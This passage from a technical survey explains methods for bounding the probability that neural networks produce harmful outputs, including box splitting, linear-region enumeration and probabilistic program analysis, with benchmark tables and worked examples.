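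*Probabilistic Output Analyses for Deterministic Programs* proves this result more generally, for any deterministic program, any finite partition of its inputs and any sound analysis of its outputs. The analysis can be an existing tool, used unchanged. With two tools, intersecting their results on each part before adding up the probabilities is better than intersecting the two final intervals. In one example, a sign analysis and a termination analysis each gave a lower bound of 0 for an event. Neither could determine alone whether the relevant inputs produced the event, but the combined analysis could, which raised the lower bound above 0.

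Boetius and colleagues prove that, under a few conditions, their bounds converge to the true value, which soundness alone does not guarantee. The probability that the score is exactly 0 must be zero. A ReLU network can violate this condition because it can be flat over a whole region, but a tiny change in the threshold fixes that. The algorithm must also eventually select every box with positive probability, which the likeliest-first rule ensures, and eventually split every coordinate. Always cutting the longest edge ensures the latter, but the faster trial-and-error rule does not. Boetius and colleagues restore the guarantee by cutting the longest edge at regular intervals, with little loss of speed.

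The bounds must also narrow to a single value as the box shrinks to a point. Interval arithmetic and CROWN both meet this requirement, but the proof for CROWN is harder because its bounds can get worse on a smaller box. For a single ReLU with inputs from −3 to 2, CROWN uses a lower line with slope 0 and gives the correct lower limit, 0. For inputs from −1 to 2, it uses slope 1, and the lower limit falls to −1. The proof shows that CROWN's range always lies inside that of a cruder method, whose range does narrow steadily.

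Even convergent bounds can't confirm that a probability is within a limit it exactly equals. In the sensor example, if a regulator allowed a harm probability of exactly 0.0625, the upper bound would keep approaching that limit without ever reaching it. The guarantee also has a practical gap because the published algorithm ignores floating-point rounding when it adds up probabilities, although according to the paper it could be extended to cover this.

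### Which input distributions it accepts

The algorithm needs an exact formula for the probability of a box. For independent inputs, this is the product of the probabilities for each coordinate, computed from that input's cumulative distribution function. The algorithm also works with discrete inputs, mixtures, and Bayesian networks, which describe how each variable depends on a few others.

Correlated Gaussian inputs have no such formula, but a Gaussian vector $z$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma = AA^\top$ has the same distribution as $Ax + \mu$, where the coordinates of $x$ are independent standard normal variables. The analyst can therefore add $Ax + \mu$ to the front of the network as an extra affine layer and split the space of $x$ instead. For example, if the two sensor readings were standard normal with correlation 0.8, they could be written as $z_1 = x_1$ and $z_2 = 0.8x_1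 + 0.6x_2$, and their difference would be $0.2x_1 - 0.6x_2$. The new layer merges with the network's own first layer, so in this case the correlation does not loosen the bounds.

Conditional probabilities take more work to bound because each is a ratio of two unconditional probabilities. Boetius and colleagues bound every probability in the formula separately and combine the intervals by interval arithmetic. They use this mainly for demographic parity, a fairness condition that requires a disadvantaged group's approval rate to be at least some fraction, often 0.8, of an advantaged group's. Interval arithmetic ignores how the four probabilities in this condition are related, but the resulting error disappears as their intervals narrow to points.

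### How fast the bounds tighten

Boetius and colleagues ran their experiments on a 2013 desktop processor without a GPU. The first comparison used FairSquare's benchmark, which has 18 fairness problems about predicting a high salary from two or three inputs besides sex. On the 14 problems that both tools solved, the new algorithm took a median of 4 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for FairSquare. It also solved the other four in under a minute each, while FairSquare failed to solve them in 15 minutes. However, the benchmark's networks are tiny, with a single hidden layer of one or two neurons.

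The benchmark's distributions give some probability to impossible people, such as those with a negative age. When Boetius and colleagues restricted the distributions to realistic values, most problems became easier, but one that had taken 56 seconds was not solved within 15 minutes, apparently because the boundary was complicated in a region that the change had made more probable. Three verdicts also changed from fair to unfair, although the networks were the same.

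A second comparison was with SpaceScanner, which divides the input space into regions with slanted faces. Both bounded how often an ACAS Xu network gives each of its five possible outputs when two of its inputs vary slightly. The method took 21 seconds on average, while SpaceScanner took 33 minutes. SpaceScanner's code isn't public, so its time comes from the original paper, whose experiments used a faster machine and different reference inputs. Those differences can't explain such a large gap, but the comparison covers only problems with two varying inputs.

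Progress is slower when all five inputs vary uniformly over a large region. The next table shows bounds on how often three ACAS Xu networks violate a safety property. The exact rates come from a separate tool that keeps splitting until almost none of the input region is undecided.

| | Network 4,3 | Network 4,9 | Network 5,8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
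| Bounds after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| Bounds after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact rate | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time for exact rate | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

Between one minute and one hour, the gap shrinks by a factor of about 2.6 for the first and third networks and by about 7 for the second. By the argument about boundary cells, it should shrink by a factor of 2.8 for five inputs, since the work grows with the fourth power of $N$ and the fourth root of 60 is 2.8. Useful bounds arrive quickly, but each further digit takes much longer. A limit of 5% is settled within ten seconds for all three networks, while a limit of 1.5% is still unsettled for the first after an hour.

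To find the algorithm's limits, Boetius and colleagues built MiniACSIncome, a series of eight fairness problems based on US census data. The networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using one input in the smallest problem and eight in the largest. All the inputs are discrete, so an analyst could instead try every combination. Trying every combination is faster than the algorithm for up to three inputs, but the number of combinations grows from 38,000 with four inputs to 2.4 billion with eight. The algorithm solved the first seven problems in under 30 minutes each and failed to solve the eighth within an hour.

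Network size mattered much less. On the problem with four inputs, the running time hardly changed between ten neurons and 10,000. That fits the idea that running time depends on the boundary, but it's weak evidence about large networks in general, because the bigger networks predicted income no better than the small ones and may have learned equally simple boundaries.

### Placing the cuts with regression trees

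Cutting boxes in half ignores where the boundary lies, so Li and colleagues choose the cuts by sampling. They take the undecided box with the highest probability, run the network on random points in it, and discard most of the points whose outputs are far from the boundary. They then fit a regression tree to the remaining points. The tree cuts the box repeatedly along single coordinates, so that the outputs vary as little as possible within each part. The splitting rule also favours cuts across long sides, which keeps the parts from becoming thin slivers. CROWN then checks each part. The samples affect only where the cuts are made, so an unlucky sample can slow the method down without making the bounds wrong.

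On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, the gaps were between 0.015 and 0.076 after 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, a tool that tracks the linear regions of ReLU networks, left gaps between 0.046 and 0.120 and took longer, but it ran on a CPU while the new method ran on a GPU. Basic branch and bound, which always halved the longest edge, timed out after two hours on all nine. This result is less bad than it sounds, because a run counted as finished only when no undecided box had a probability above $10^{-5}$, and a run that times out still has valid bounds. Li and colleagues don't report those bounds, and they didn't test the better splitting rule of Boetius and colleagues.

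A second experiment is more informative because it reports both sets of bounds. It used versions of the same networks with tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation that ProbStar can't handle, and gave each method up to 30 minutes. The tree method left gaps of 0.014 to 0.078, compared with 0.016 to 0.232 for basic branch and bound. On the easiest networks the gaps were nearly equal, but the tree method took about one minute and basic branch and bound took 17 to 24.

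ProbStar is still useful where it applies. On eight of the nine original ACAS Xu networks, it proved a slightly higher lower bound on the harm probability than the tree method did, while the tree method proved a lower upper bound on all nine. Both intervals contain the true value, so an analyst can intersect them. For network 2-2, this reduces the gap between the lower and upper bounds from 0.068 to 0.056.

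The hardest test was a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs. In the four cases tested, the gaps ranged from 0.08 to 0.65. ProbStar's were wider, from 0.36 to 0.83. A gap of 0.65 is too wide for almost any decision, though these runs took only 13 to 34 seconds and ignored boxes with a probability below 0.001. Most of the improvement came from the choice of cuts. Switching from longest-edge cuts to the tree's rule reduced the average gap from about 0.92 to about 0.25. On ACAS Xu, the same change only halved the gap, from about 0.065 to 0.034. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

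They also replace the unbounded range of a Gaussian with a large box that holds more than 99.999% of the probability. Up to 0.00001 of the probability then lies outside every box and has to count as undecided. That is negligible next to a gap of 0.015, but far too much for a harm that may happen only once in a billion runs. For such a harm, the analyst would need a much larger starting box, which is easy to provide because a standard normal variable lies more than eight standard deviations from its mean with a probability of only about $10^{-15}$.

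### Where splitting the inputs stops working

*BaB-prob*, which splits on ReLUs instead of inputs, provides an outside test of the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues. The task was to prove or disprove within two minutes that a network's output satisfies its specification with a probability of at least 95% under Gaussian noise. *BaB-prob* reports these success rates:

| Networks | Inputs | Splitting inputs | Splitting ReLUs (better of two versions) |
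|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Controllers | 2–5 | 92% | 100% |
| Sentence classifier | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | 0–40% | 57–100% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

Splitting the inputs seems to achieve almost nothing for images. PROVEN, an older method that computes one pair of linear bounds for the whole input set without splitting it, did at least as well as input splitting on every MNIST network in the comparison. Halving one pixel's range barely changes the bounds, and halving every pixel's range once would produce $2^{784}$ boxes. PROVEN also makes better use of its linear bounds, because it computes the probability that each linear function is positive instead of reducing the function to a single number for the box.

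However, the two columns give different kinds of guarantees. The experiments with ReLU splits estimated probabilities by sampling, so their verdicts hold only with a stated confidence, which was above 99.99% for nearly all problems.

Other tools, such as ε-ProVe, rely more heavily on sampling. ε-ProVe gives an upper bound on the violation rate that holds with 99.9% confidence. Boetius and colleagues compared it with their own algorithm, whose bounds are certain, on 36 ACAS Xu networks. Their algorithm found a tighter bound in less time on 13 of them, but sampling offered the better trade-off on most of the others. For one network, ε-ProVe reported an upper bound of 0.00% after one second, while the certified upper bound was still 1.15% after a minute.

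*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses sampling within linear relaxation. Its verifier certifies robustness to perturbations up to 3.31 times as large as related methods do, and it answers some competition problems on which formal verifiers fail, with at least 99% confidence. A splitting algorithm that used such answers would have to account for the number of boxes. If each of the 460 verdicts in the sensor example had up to a 1% chance of being wrong, four or five errors would be unsurprising. To be 99% sure that all 460 were right, an analyst would need about 99.998% confidence in each.

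## Exact probabilities for ReLU networks from their linear regions

Box splitting always leaves some probability mass undecided when the boundary between harm and safety slants, because the faces of a box are parallel to the axes. If the network uses only ReLUs and harm is a linear condition on its output, the boundary consists of flat pieces, and an analyst can cut along them exactly, which in principle leaves no mass undecided. However, the cuts may produce very many regions, and finding the probability of even one can be hard.

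### One polytope for each pattern

The activation pattern of an input records which ReLUs are on, meaning that their own input is positive. Under a fixed pattern, every ReLU either passes on its input unchanged or outputs 0, so the whole network reduces to one affine function. Each ReLU's state also places one linear inequality on the network's input, so the inputs with a given pattern fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces.

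In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) analyze a network with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and two hidden layers of three ReLUs each. The ReLUs in the first layer receive $x$, $y$ and $-y$. If the first two are on, $x$ and $y$ are both positive, and the first ReLU of the second layer receives $y - x$. If that one is on too, $y > x$, so the network outputs $-x$ throughout the wedge $y > x > 0$. Six ReLUs allow 64 on/off patterns, but only seven occur, and two of those each cover only a ray, which has no area. On the other five regions, the network computes only three distinct affine functions.

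Researchers use at least six conflicting definitions of a linear region, which give this network 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions. The choice of definition hardly matters when computing a probability. If the inputs have a density, a ray has probability 0, and merging two regions with the same function leaves the total probability unchanged.

The calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with the input box and go through the ReLUs layer by layer. Wherever a ReLU can be both on and off within a polytope, cut the polytope in two along the plane where the ReLU's input is 0. A linear program can check that neither part is empty.
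2. After the last ReLU, each polytope has a single affine output function. Add the harm condition as a further inequality and discard the polytopes that become empty.
3. Compute the probability of each remaining polytope under the input distribution.
4. Add up these probabilities. The polytopes meet only along their faces, so the sum is the harm probability.

In the sensor example, the two ReLUs can't both be on, and both are off only on the diagonal, which has no area. The rest of the square consists of two triangles, with one ReLU on in each. Where $x_1 > x_2$, the disagreement is $x_1 - x_2$, and the condition $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0.75$ holds on a smaller triangle with corners (0.75, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.25). The other half of the square contains its mirror image. Each has an area of 0.03125, so the exact harm probability is 0.0625. This calculation uses two polytopes, while a grid of 8,100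 cells left a gap of 1/90 between the bounds.

### How many regions there are

With few inputs, geometry rules out most of the $2^k$ patterns of $k$ ReLUs. In a network with one hidden layer of $n$ ReLUs and $d$ inputs, each ReLU contributes one plane, and $n$ planes divide the input space into at most

$$\binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{d}$$

regions. With 50 ReLUs and two inputs this is 1,276, compared with about $10^{15}$ patterns. Every further hidden layer can divide each existing region again in the same way. For $h$ hidden layers of at most $n$ ReLUs, the number of regions therefore grows no faster than $n^{hd}$, the limit given by Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. Extra width raises the base of this expression, while extra depth or extra inputs raise the exponent, which is much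 worse.

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Multiplying the limits for the six layers gives a ceiling of about $2 \times 10^{38}$ regions. Trained networks come nowhere near it on the input sets that people actually analyse. Tran, Choi and colleagues, in *StarV*, a paper on the tool that now contains ProbStar, enumerated the regions of several ACAS Xu networks on 16 processor cores. Here are the results for three of them, each with a different safety property:

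| Network | Polytopes discarded on the way | Polytopes at the end | Reported harm probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | None | 376,352 | 0.0000091 | 21 minutes |
| 1-6 | Those with probability below 0.00001 | 4,874 | 0.0000039 to 0.054 | 4 minutes |
| 1-7 | None | 500 | 0.987 | 8 seconds |
| 1-9 | None | 471 | 0.989 | 7 seconds |

The properties for networks 1-7 and 1-9 concern much smaller sets of inputs. On a small set most ReLUs are stable, and a stable ReLU causes no cut. Network size alone is therefore a poor predictor of the number of regions, and there is no quick way to find the number in advance. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, and that with two or more layers even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard. In practice, the analyst runs the enumeration with a time limit and sees how far it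 gets.

Discarding improbable polytopes, as in the second row, saves time but can make the upper bound much looser. The discarded polytopes count as undecided, and the probabilities of thousands of them can add up. For network 1-6, they raise the upper bound from about one in 100,000 to about one in 20.

### Finding the probability of a polytope

If the inputs are uniform, the probability of a polytope is its volume divided by that of the input box. For a few inputs, software can cut the polytope into simplices (triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional relatives) and add up their volumes in exact fractions. For many inputs, computing the exact volume is #P-hard, even for a cube cut by a single plane. The usual formula for the cut cube has one term per corner of the cube, so it has 32 terms for five inputs but over a billion for 30. Computing the probabilities would therefore be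 hard even for a network with no ReLUs.

Exact calculation becomes difficult sooner with Gaussian inputs. The probability that they satisfy one linear inequality is easy to compute, because a weighted sum of Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian. With several inequalities, there is generally no closed formula for the probability, so the analyst has to integrate numerically.

ProbStar represents a set of values as $c + V\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a Gaussian vector restricted by inequalities $C\alpha \le d$. An affine layer changes only $c$ and $V$, and cutting along a ReLU adds a row to $C$. The probability of a final set is then the probability that $\alpha$ satisfies all the inequalities, as Tran (2025) explains in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*. In more than a few dimensions, the standard ways to compute this probability average over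 sampled points and return an estimate whose error is also estimated rather than proved. "Exact" methods of this kind therefore compute the regions exactly but only approximate their probabilities.

There is some reason to doubt that the numerical error is always tiny. Tran and colleagues also ran network 1-6 on ten million random inputs and report a harm probability of 0.0000004, which means four harmful samples. If the enumerated value of 0.0000091 were right, there should have been about 90. Chance can't explain the difference. The cause could be the integration, the sampling or some difference between the two set-ups, and Tran and colleagues don't say which.

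The figure also covers only part of the input distribution, because Tran and colleagues restrict the Gaussian inputs to a box that holds 98.66% of their probability. If real inputs can fall outside the box, the remaining 1.34% is undecided, and the upper bound for network 1-6 rises from 0.0000091 to 0.0134.

The analyst can compute sound lower and upper bounds on the probability, with a small gap between them, by covering each polytope with boxes. The Gaussian probability of a box is easy to bound if the inputs are independent. A box satisfies a linear inequality if its worst corner does, so the analyst can check boxes against the polytope without running the network. Boxes inside the polytope count towards both bounds, and boxes that only touch it count towards the upper bound alone.

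### SpaceScanner, ProbStar and weighted model integration

SpaceScanner, which took 33 minutes where box splitting took 21 seconds, finds linear regions by running the network on concrete inputs. *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks* (Converse, Filieri and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. The tool records the constraints that define each input's activation pattern and rejects later inputs that produce a pattern already seen. It then bounds the probability that an input satisfies the constraints collected so far. The analyst can stop at any point with a sound interval, and exploring more patterns narrows it. SpaceScanner therefore treats the probability measure more rigorously than ProbStar does. Păsăreanu, Converse and colleagues (2020) had applied the same approach to ACAS Xu a few months earlier in *On the probabilistic analysis of neural networks*. The comparison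 with box splitting varied only two inputs, so SpaceScanner has not been shown to handle many.

ProbStar, from 2023, has handled larger networks. It completed 90 ACAS Xu problems in roughly 24 hours, each taking between 5 seconds and 2 hours. Its gaps were much wider on the rocket-landing controller, which has nine inputs but only 100 ReLUs in five layers, a third as many as the ACAS Xu networks. For the controller, Li and colleagues had ProbStar discard every polytope with a probability below 0.001, a threshold a hundred times higher than the one they used for ACAS Xu, so the number of inputs may be only part of the reason for the wider gaps.

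Later versions accept other piecewise linear activations, such as the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope where an ordinary ReLU is flat. They also handle a network that controls a linear physical system over many time steps. For a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons, checking one property over 50 steps took 29 seconds.

Properties that unfold over time require further computation. The sets of inputs that lead to harm at different moments can overlap, so their probabilities can't just be added. Tran corrects for this with inclusion-exclusion, which adds the probabilities of the single sets, subtracts those of the pairwise overlaps, adds back those of the triple overlaps, and so on. For $n$ sets this can take $2^n - 1$ terms.

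One set of results for the cruise controller looks wrong. Tran reports bounds on the probability that the car comes too close to the one ahead at some point within $T$ steps and stays too close for the next five. The bounds are 0.01902 and 0.01907 for $T = 20$, and 0.0121 and 0.0125 for $T = 30$. But a car that does this within 20 steps has also done it within 30, so the probability can't be lower for $T = 30$. Unless something else changed between the two runs, at least one of these intervals doesn't contain the true value.

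Weighted model integration writes the network and the harm condition as one logical formula that combines true-or-false variables (such as whether a ReLU is on) with linear inequalities, then integrates a weight function over everything that satisfies the formula. If the input density is piecewise polynomial with rational coefficients, its integral over each polytope with rational corners is a rational number, which software can compute without rounding. A Gaussian density must first be replaced by a piecewise polynomial approximation, so the error comes from the density rather than the integration, and the result is sound only if that error has a proved bound. It remains unclear how fast the method is for networks, since the work that applied it to general probabilistic verification came with neither code nor running times, according to Boetius and colleagues.

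### What the hardness results still support

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, prove that counting a network's harmful inputs is #P-complete when the inputs lie on a finite grid. They start from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that at least one of the three alternatives in every clause of a formula holds. An older construction turns any such formula into a ReLU network, and the paper shows that each solution of the formula then corresponds to exactly one harmful input. Counting harmful inputs is therefore at least as hard as counting solutions, a standard #P-complete problem. A fast general method for counting harmful inputs would give a fast method for every problem in #P, and hardly anyone expects one to exist, though nobody has proved that it doesn't.

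The paper's own exact counter splits boxes until every box is decided. In a small example, it finds 8,951 harmful points out of 10,201, or about 87.7%. This figure is exact for a grid with a spacing of 0.01, which is another sense of "exact".

The theorem doesn't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. AI refuted that conjecture in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow described the same month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Some earlier results in this area did depend on it. Froese and colleagues used it to conclude that going through all the regions is essentially the best possible method for several verification problems, and Stargalla and colleagues used it to derive lower bounds on the time needed to count regions. The deductions are still valid, but the hypothesis they start from is false, so these results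 could still be true but would need a different argument.

The NP-hardness proofs in both papers still hold, as does the proof by Froese and colleagues that deciding whether a network ever gives a positive output is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. If a further conjecture holds, this suggests that the number of inputs must appear in the exponent of the running time, as it does in $n^{hd}$. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied that conjecture but can no longer be used to support it, so the conjecture is open.

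This reopens the possibility of a much faster method that avoids listing every region. It does not make enumeration itself faster, because enumeration takes at least as long as writing out the list.

### When to enumerate and when to split boxes

Box splitting is the better default. It works with any activation that bound propagation can handle, it gives a usable interval within seconds, and the probability of a box is easy to compute soundly. Enumeration is worth trying when a ReLU network has few inputs, the input set leaves most ReLUs stable, and boxes are not precise enough for the decision, as when the harm is rare. On the ACAS Xu problems in the previous section, box splitting still left gaps of 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points after an hour, too wide to show that a probability is below one in 100,000. For a limit that small, the numerical integration used with enumeration also needs a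 proved error bound.

The analyst can also combine the two methods by splitting boxes until few ReLUs remain unstable in the undecided ones, then enumerating the patterns only in those boxes. On the 10 × 10 grid for the sensors, both ReLUs are stable in all ten undecided cells, so each cell needs only one cut, along the line where the disagreement equals 0.75. The harmful part is 87.5% of the area in four of the cells and 12.5% in the other six, which contributes 0.035 + 0.0075 = 0.0425. Adding the 0.02 from the two harmful cells gives an exact probability of 0.0625, which closes the gap of 0.1 between the bounds without further splitting.

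## Placing the network inside the analysis of a whole program

Splitting and enumeration both assume that the random draws go straight into the network and that the network's output alone determines whether a run is harmful. In a whole program, other steps may come before and after the network, the number of draws can differ between runs, and observations can give some runs more weight than others. Beutner and colleagues handle such programs by splitting the space of traces instead of the network's input space.

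### Running a program on intervals

An interval trace is a list of intervals between 0 and 1, one for each draw. It represents every ordinary trace whose values lie in those intervals. The program runs on it with every quantity replaced by an interval and every operation by its interval version. The run produces one interval for the returned value and another for the weight. The volume of an interval trace is the product of the lengths of its intervals, which is also the probability of drawing values inside it.

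In the lost pedestrian example, the interval trace [0.1, 0.2], [0.7, 0.8], [0.6, 1] covers runs that start between 0.3 and 0.6 km from home. The first step is between 0.7 and 0.8 km long, and the third draw points it towards home. Every such step reaches home, so the total distance is between 0.7 and 0.8 km. The step counter showed 1.1 km, which gives these runs a weight between 0.0013 and 0.044. The volume of the interval trace is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.004, so it adds between 0.000005 and 0.00018 to the total weight of runs that start between 0.3 and 0.6 km from home.

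To bound the total weight of harmful runs, the analyst adds up such pieces. Write $v(t)$ for the volume of interval trace $t$, and $w^-(t)$ and $w^+(t)$ for the limits on its weight. Then

$$\sum_{t \text{ surely harmful}} v(t)\,w^-(t) \;\le\; \int_H w(s)\,ds \;\le\; \sum_{t \text{ possibly harmful}} v(t)\,w^+(t).$$

The lower bound requires that the interval traces don't overlap, since an overlap would count some runs twice. The upper bound requires that they cover almost every possible sequence of draws. For a program with one draw, the intervals [0, 0.6] and [0.3, 1] cover every possible draw but overlap, so they can give an upper bound but not a lower one.

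Beutner and colleagues prove that both bounds are sound and that the method is complete for programs that finish with probability 1. The completeness proof needs mild conditions on the built-in functions, and it requires that each drawn value appear at most once in each branch condition, in each weight and in the returned value. Without the limit on repeated use, a program could branch on the sign of $x - x$, which interval arithmetic cannot determine however short the interval for $x$ is.

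### Summarising recursion

Recursion complicates this because the pedestrian may change direction any number of times, so no finite set of interval traces can follow every run to the end. Beutner and colleagues' tool, GuBPI, follows each run to a chosen depth and replaces any remaining recursion with a summary, which they call an interval type. The summary gives one interval for the result of the recursive call and another for the factor by which the call multiplies the weight. For a pedestrian between −1 and 4 km from home, the summary is that the rest of the walk adds at least 0 km, with no upper bound, and leaves the weight unchanged.

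This is crude but useful, because the step counter reading gives long walks a low weight. Once the pedestrian has walked 1.5 km, the total cannot fall below that, so the weight is at most 0.0013, compared with 3.99 for a walk of exactly 1.1 km. The unexplored long walks therefore add little to the upper bound and nothing to the lower bound.

The summary is much less useful when the program returns the result of the recursion. For a random walk that returns its final position, the tightest available interval is the whole real line, so every run beyond the depth limit stays undecided. If the weight can also grow without limit, the upper bound may be infinite.

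### What GuBPI can handle

GuBPI first lists the program's paths by treating every draw as an unknown, following both branches of each conditional and recording the conditions that lead to each path. If the conditions on a path are linear, the path's traces form a polytope. GuBPI can then split the ranges of the linear expressions instead of the range of every draw, which usually takes fewer pieces.

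Beutner and colleagues compared GuBPI with an earlier tool by Sankaranarayanan and others on small programs without observations. Four of the results were:

| Program and query | Earlier tool | Time | GuBPI | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tug-of-war, query 1 | 0.6126–0.6227 | 1.3 s | 0.6134–0.6135 | 0.7 s |
| herman-3, query 1 | 0.3750–0.4091 | 0.5 s | 0.3749–0.3751 | 124 s |
| ex-fig6, query 1 | 0.1619–0.7956 | 1.3 s | 0.1899–0.1903 | 21 s |
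| ex-fig6, query 4 | 0.4400–3.0956 | 4.0 s | 0.8682–0.9666 | 27 s |

GuBPI is usually slower than the earlier tool but gives much tighter bounds, although their results contradict each other on a few benchmarks. It also handles observations, non-uniform draws and nonlinear conditions, which the earlier tool does not. GuBPI took between 21 and 192 seconds on each of six recursive models, and 84 minutes on the pedestrian model.

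GuBPI's running time grows quickly with the number of random values. It needed 39 seconds for a one-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians and four hours for the two-dimensional version. GuBPI also suffers from path explosion, since each additional conditional can double the number of paths. For one benchmark without loops, it could not even list the paths in a reasonable time.

Later methods avoid listing paths. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Static Posterior Inference of Bayesian Probabilistic Programming via Polynomial Solving*, look for a polynomial in the program's variables whose expected value does not rise when the loop runs once more. Under suitable conditions, such a polynomial is an upper bound on the expected final weight. On their machine, the pedestrian example took 53 minutes, compared with 88 for GuBPI. With a much less accurate step counter, the times were 42 and 648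 seconds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rounding in the numerical solvers can make these bounds wrong.

Their language also has only addition, subtraction, multiplication and conditionals, so a ReLU network would have to be written as a long list of conditionals. Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, automate upper bounds for loops too, but only for discrete programs, so their method excludes a network that takes continuous sensor values as input.

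### Two ways to insert a network

An analyst can write each ReLU as a conditional that returns $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. GuBPI's paths then correspond to activation patterns, and the polytope for each path is the region where its pattern occurs. An ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ paths, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

Most of these paths contain no traces, and the region enumeration described earlier ended with 376,352 polytopes for one such network. But GuBPI's algorithm, as Beutner and colleagues outline it, follows both branches without checking whether any draws satisfy the conditions. Even with such a check, repeated calls to the network can multiply the number of paths. With 500 regions per call, ten calls allow up to $500^{10}$ paths, or about $10^{27}$.

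The alternative is to treat the network as one built-in function, like addition. The analysis then needs only a rule that takes an interval for each input and returns an interval containing every possible output. Interval arithmetic, zonotopes and linear relaxation all provide such a rule. The network adds no paths, however many ReLUs it has. But later steps receive only an interval for the output, whereas a path would provide an exact linear formula.

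The analysis remains sound when the program contains a network. Beutner and colleagues prove, by following the program step by step, that every ordinary run covered by an interval trace has its value and weight inside the computed intervals. For the network's step, the proof requires only that the rule's interval contain every output.

Treating the network as a single function helps meet one condition for completeness, that a draw appears only once. The sensor network uses $x_1$ in both ReLUs when it is written out in full, but only once when it is a built-in function. But the completeness proof also assumes that the rule for a function returns its exact range, and bound propagation usually returns a wider one. The bounds on the harm probability still converge under the same conditions as for box splitting.

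### The end-to-end bound

Suppose that the interval traces cover almost all sequences of draws and do not overlap. The analyst runs the program on each one, uses the network's rule wherever the program calls the network, and compares the final value with the harm condition. Each interval trace is then harmful, safe or undecided. Four sums follow:

$$H^- = \sum_{\text{harmful}} v\,w^-, \qquad H^+ = \sum_{\text{harmful or undecided}} v\,w^+,$$
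$$S^- = \sum_{\text{safe}} v\,w^-, \qquad S^+ = \sum_{\text{safe or undecided}} v\,w^+.$$

The total weight of harmful runs lies between $H^-$ and $H^+$, and that of safe runs lies between $S^-$ and $S^+$. The harm probability is the harmful weight divided by the sum of both. It rises with the harmful weight and falls with the safe weight, so

$$\frac{H^-}{H^- + S^+} \;\le\; P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \frac{H^+}{H^+ + S^-}.$$

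If the program has no observations, every weight is 1 and the gap is the undecided mass, as before.

The sensor program shows what an observation costs. Suppose that a warning lamp lights up with a probability equal to the first reading, and that an operator has seen it lit:

```
x1 = draw uniform(0, 1)
x2 = draw uniform(0, 1)
observe that the lamp is lit (weight x1)
g  = network(x1, x2)
return g        (harm means g >= 0.75)
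```

The true harm probability is still 0.0625. Swapping the two readings doesn't change the disagreement, so the first reading averages 0.5 over the harmful runs, just as it does over all runs.

On the 10 × 10 grid, two cells are harmful, ten are undecided and 88 are safe. The weight lies between 0 and 0.1 in the leftmost column, between 0.1 and 0.2 in the next, and so on. Adding up the cells' contributions gives $H^- = 0.009$, $H^+ = 0.066$, $S^- = 0.396$ and $S^+ = 0.539$. The harm probability is therefore between 0.016 and 0.143.

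Without the lamp, the bounds on this grid were 0.02 and 0.12. They would be the same with the lamp if the analysis used the exact total weight of each cell. Replacing the exact weights with intervals widens the gap between the bounds from 0.1 to 0.126, although the network's bounds do not change.

### A generator and a classifier as one program

Few published analyses treat a program with a network inside it this way. *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2020) presents an early one, PROLIP, for programs with three steps. The program draws a vector of independent standard normal values, called the latent vector. A generator network turns this vector into an image, and a classifier network then classifies the image. The generator models the images that the classifier will receive, so it provides a distribution over input images.

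The aim is to prove that the classifier is probably stable. If the program draws two images at random and they are close together, then with high probability the classifier's outputs should differ by at most $k$ times the distance between the images. PROLIP works on one box of latent vectors at a time:

1. Push the latent box through the generator with interval arithmetic, which gives a box of images.
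2. Bound the classifier's Lipschitz constant on that box of images from intervals for its partial derivatives.
3. Compute the diagonal of the image box, which is the greatest possible distance between two images in it.
4. Compute the probability that two independent latent vectors both fall in the latent box.

Mangal and colleagues chose boxes because networks have so many branches that analysing each path separately does not suit them, and because the Gaussian probability of a box is easy to compute. Their language expresses a ReLU as a conditional. When interval arithmetic can't determine which branch applies, the analysis runs both and merges the results into a single interval. The number of paths therefore never grows, but the result is as loose as if the ReLU were a built-in function with an interval rule.

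The experiments used generators with 100 latent dimensions and three classifiers, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and two for small photographs (CIFAR-10). For each classifier, Mangal and colleagues picked five random latent vectors and put boxes of three sizes around each. These are the resulting bounds on the Lipschitz constant:

| Half-width of latent box | MNIST | Small CIFAR-10 classifier | Large CIFAR-10 classifier |
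|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 10.7–17.5 | 181,000–325,000 | 5.3–6.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.001 | 115.4 | 421,800 | 8.07 × 10¹⁴ |
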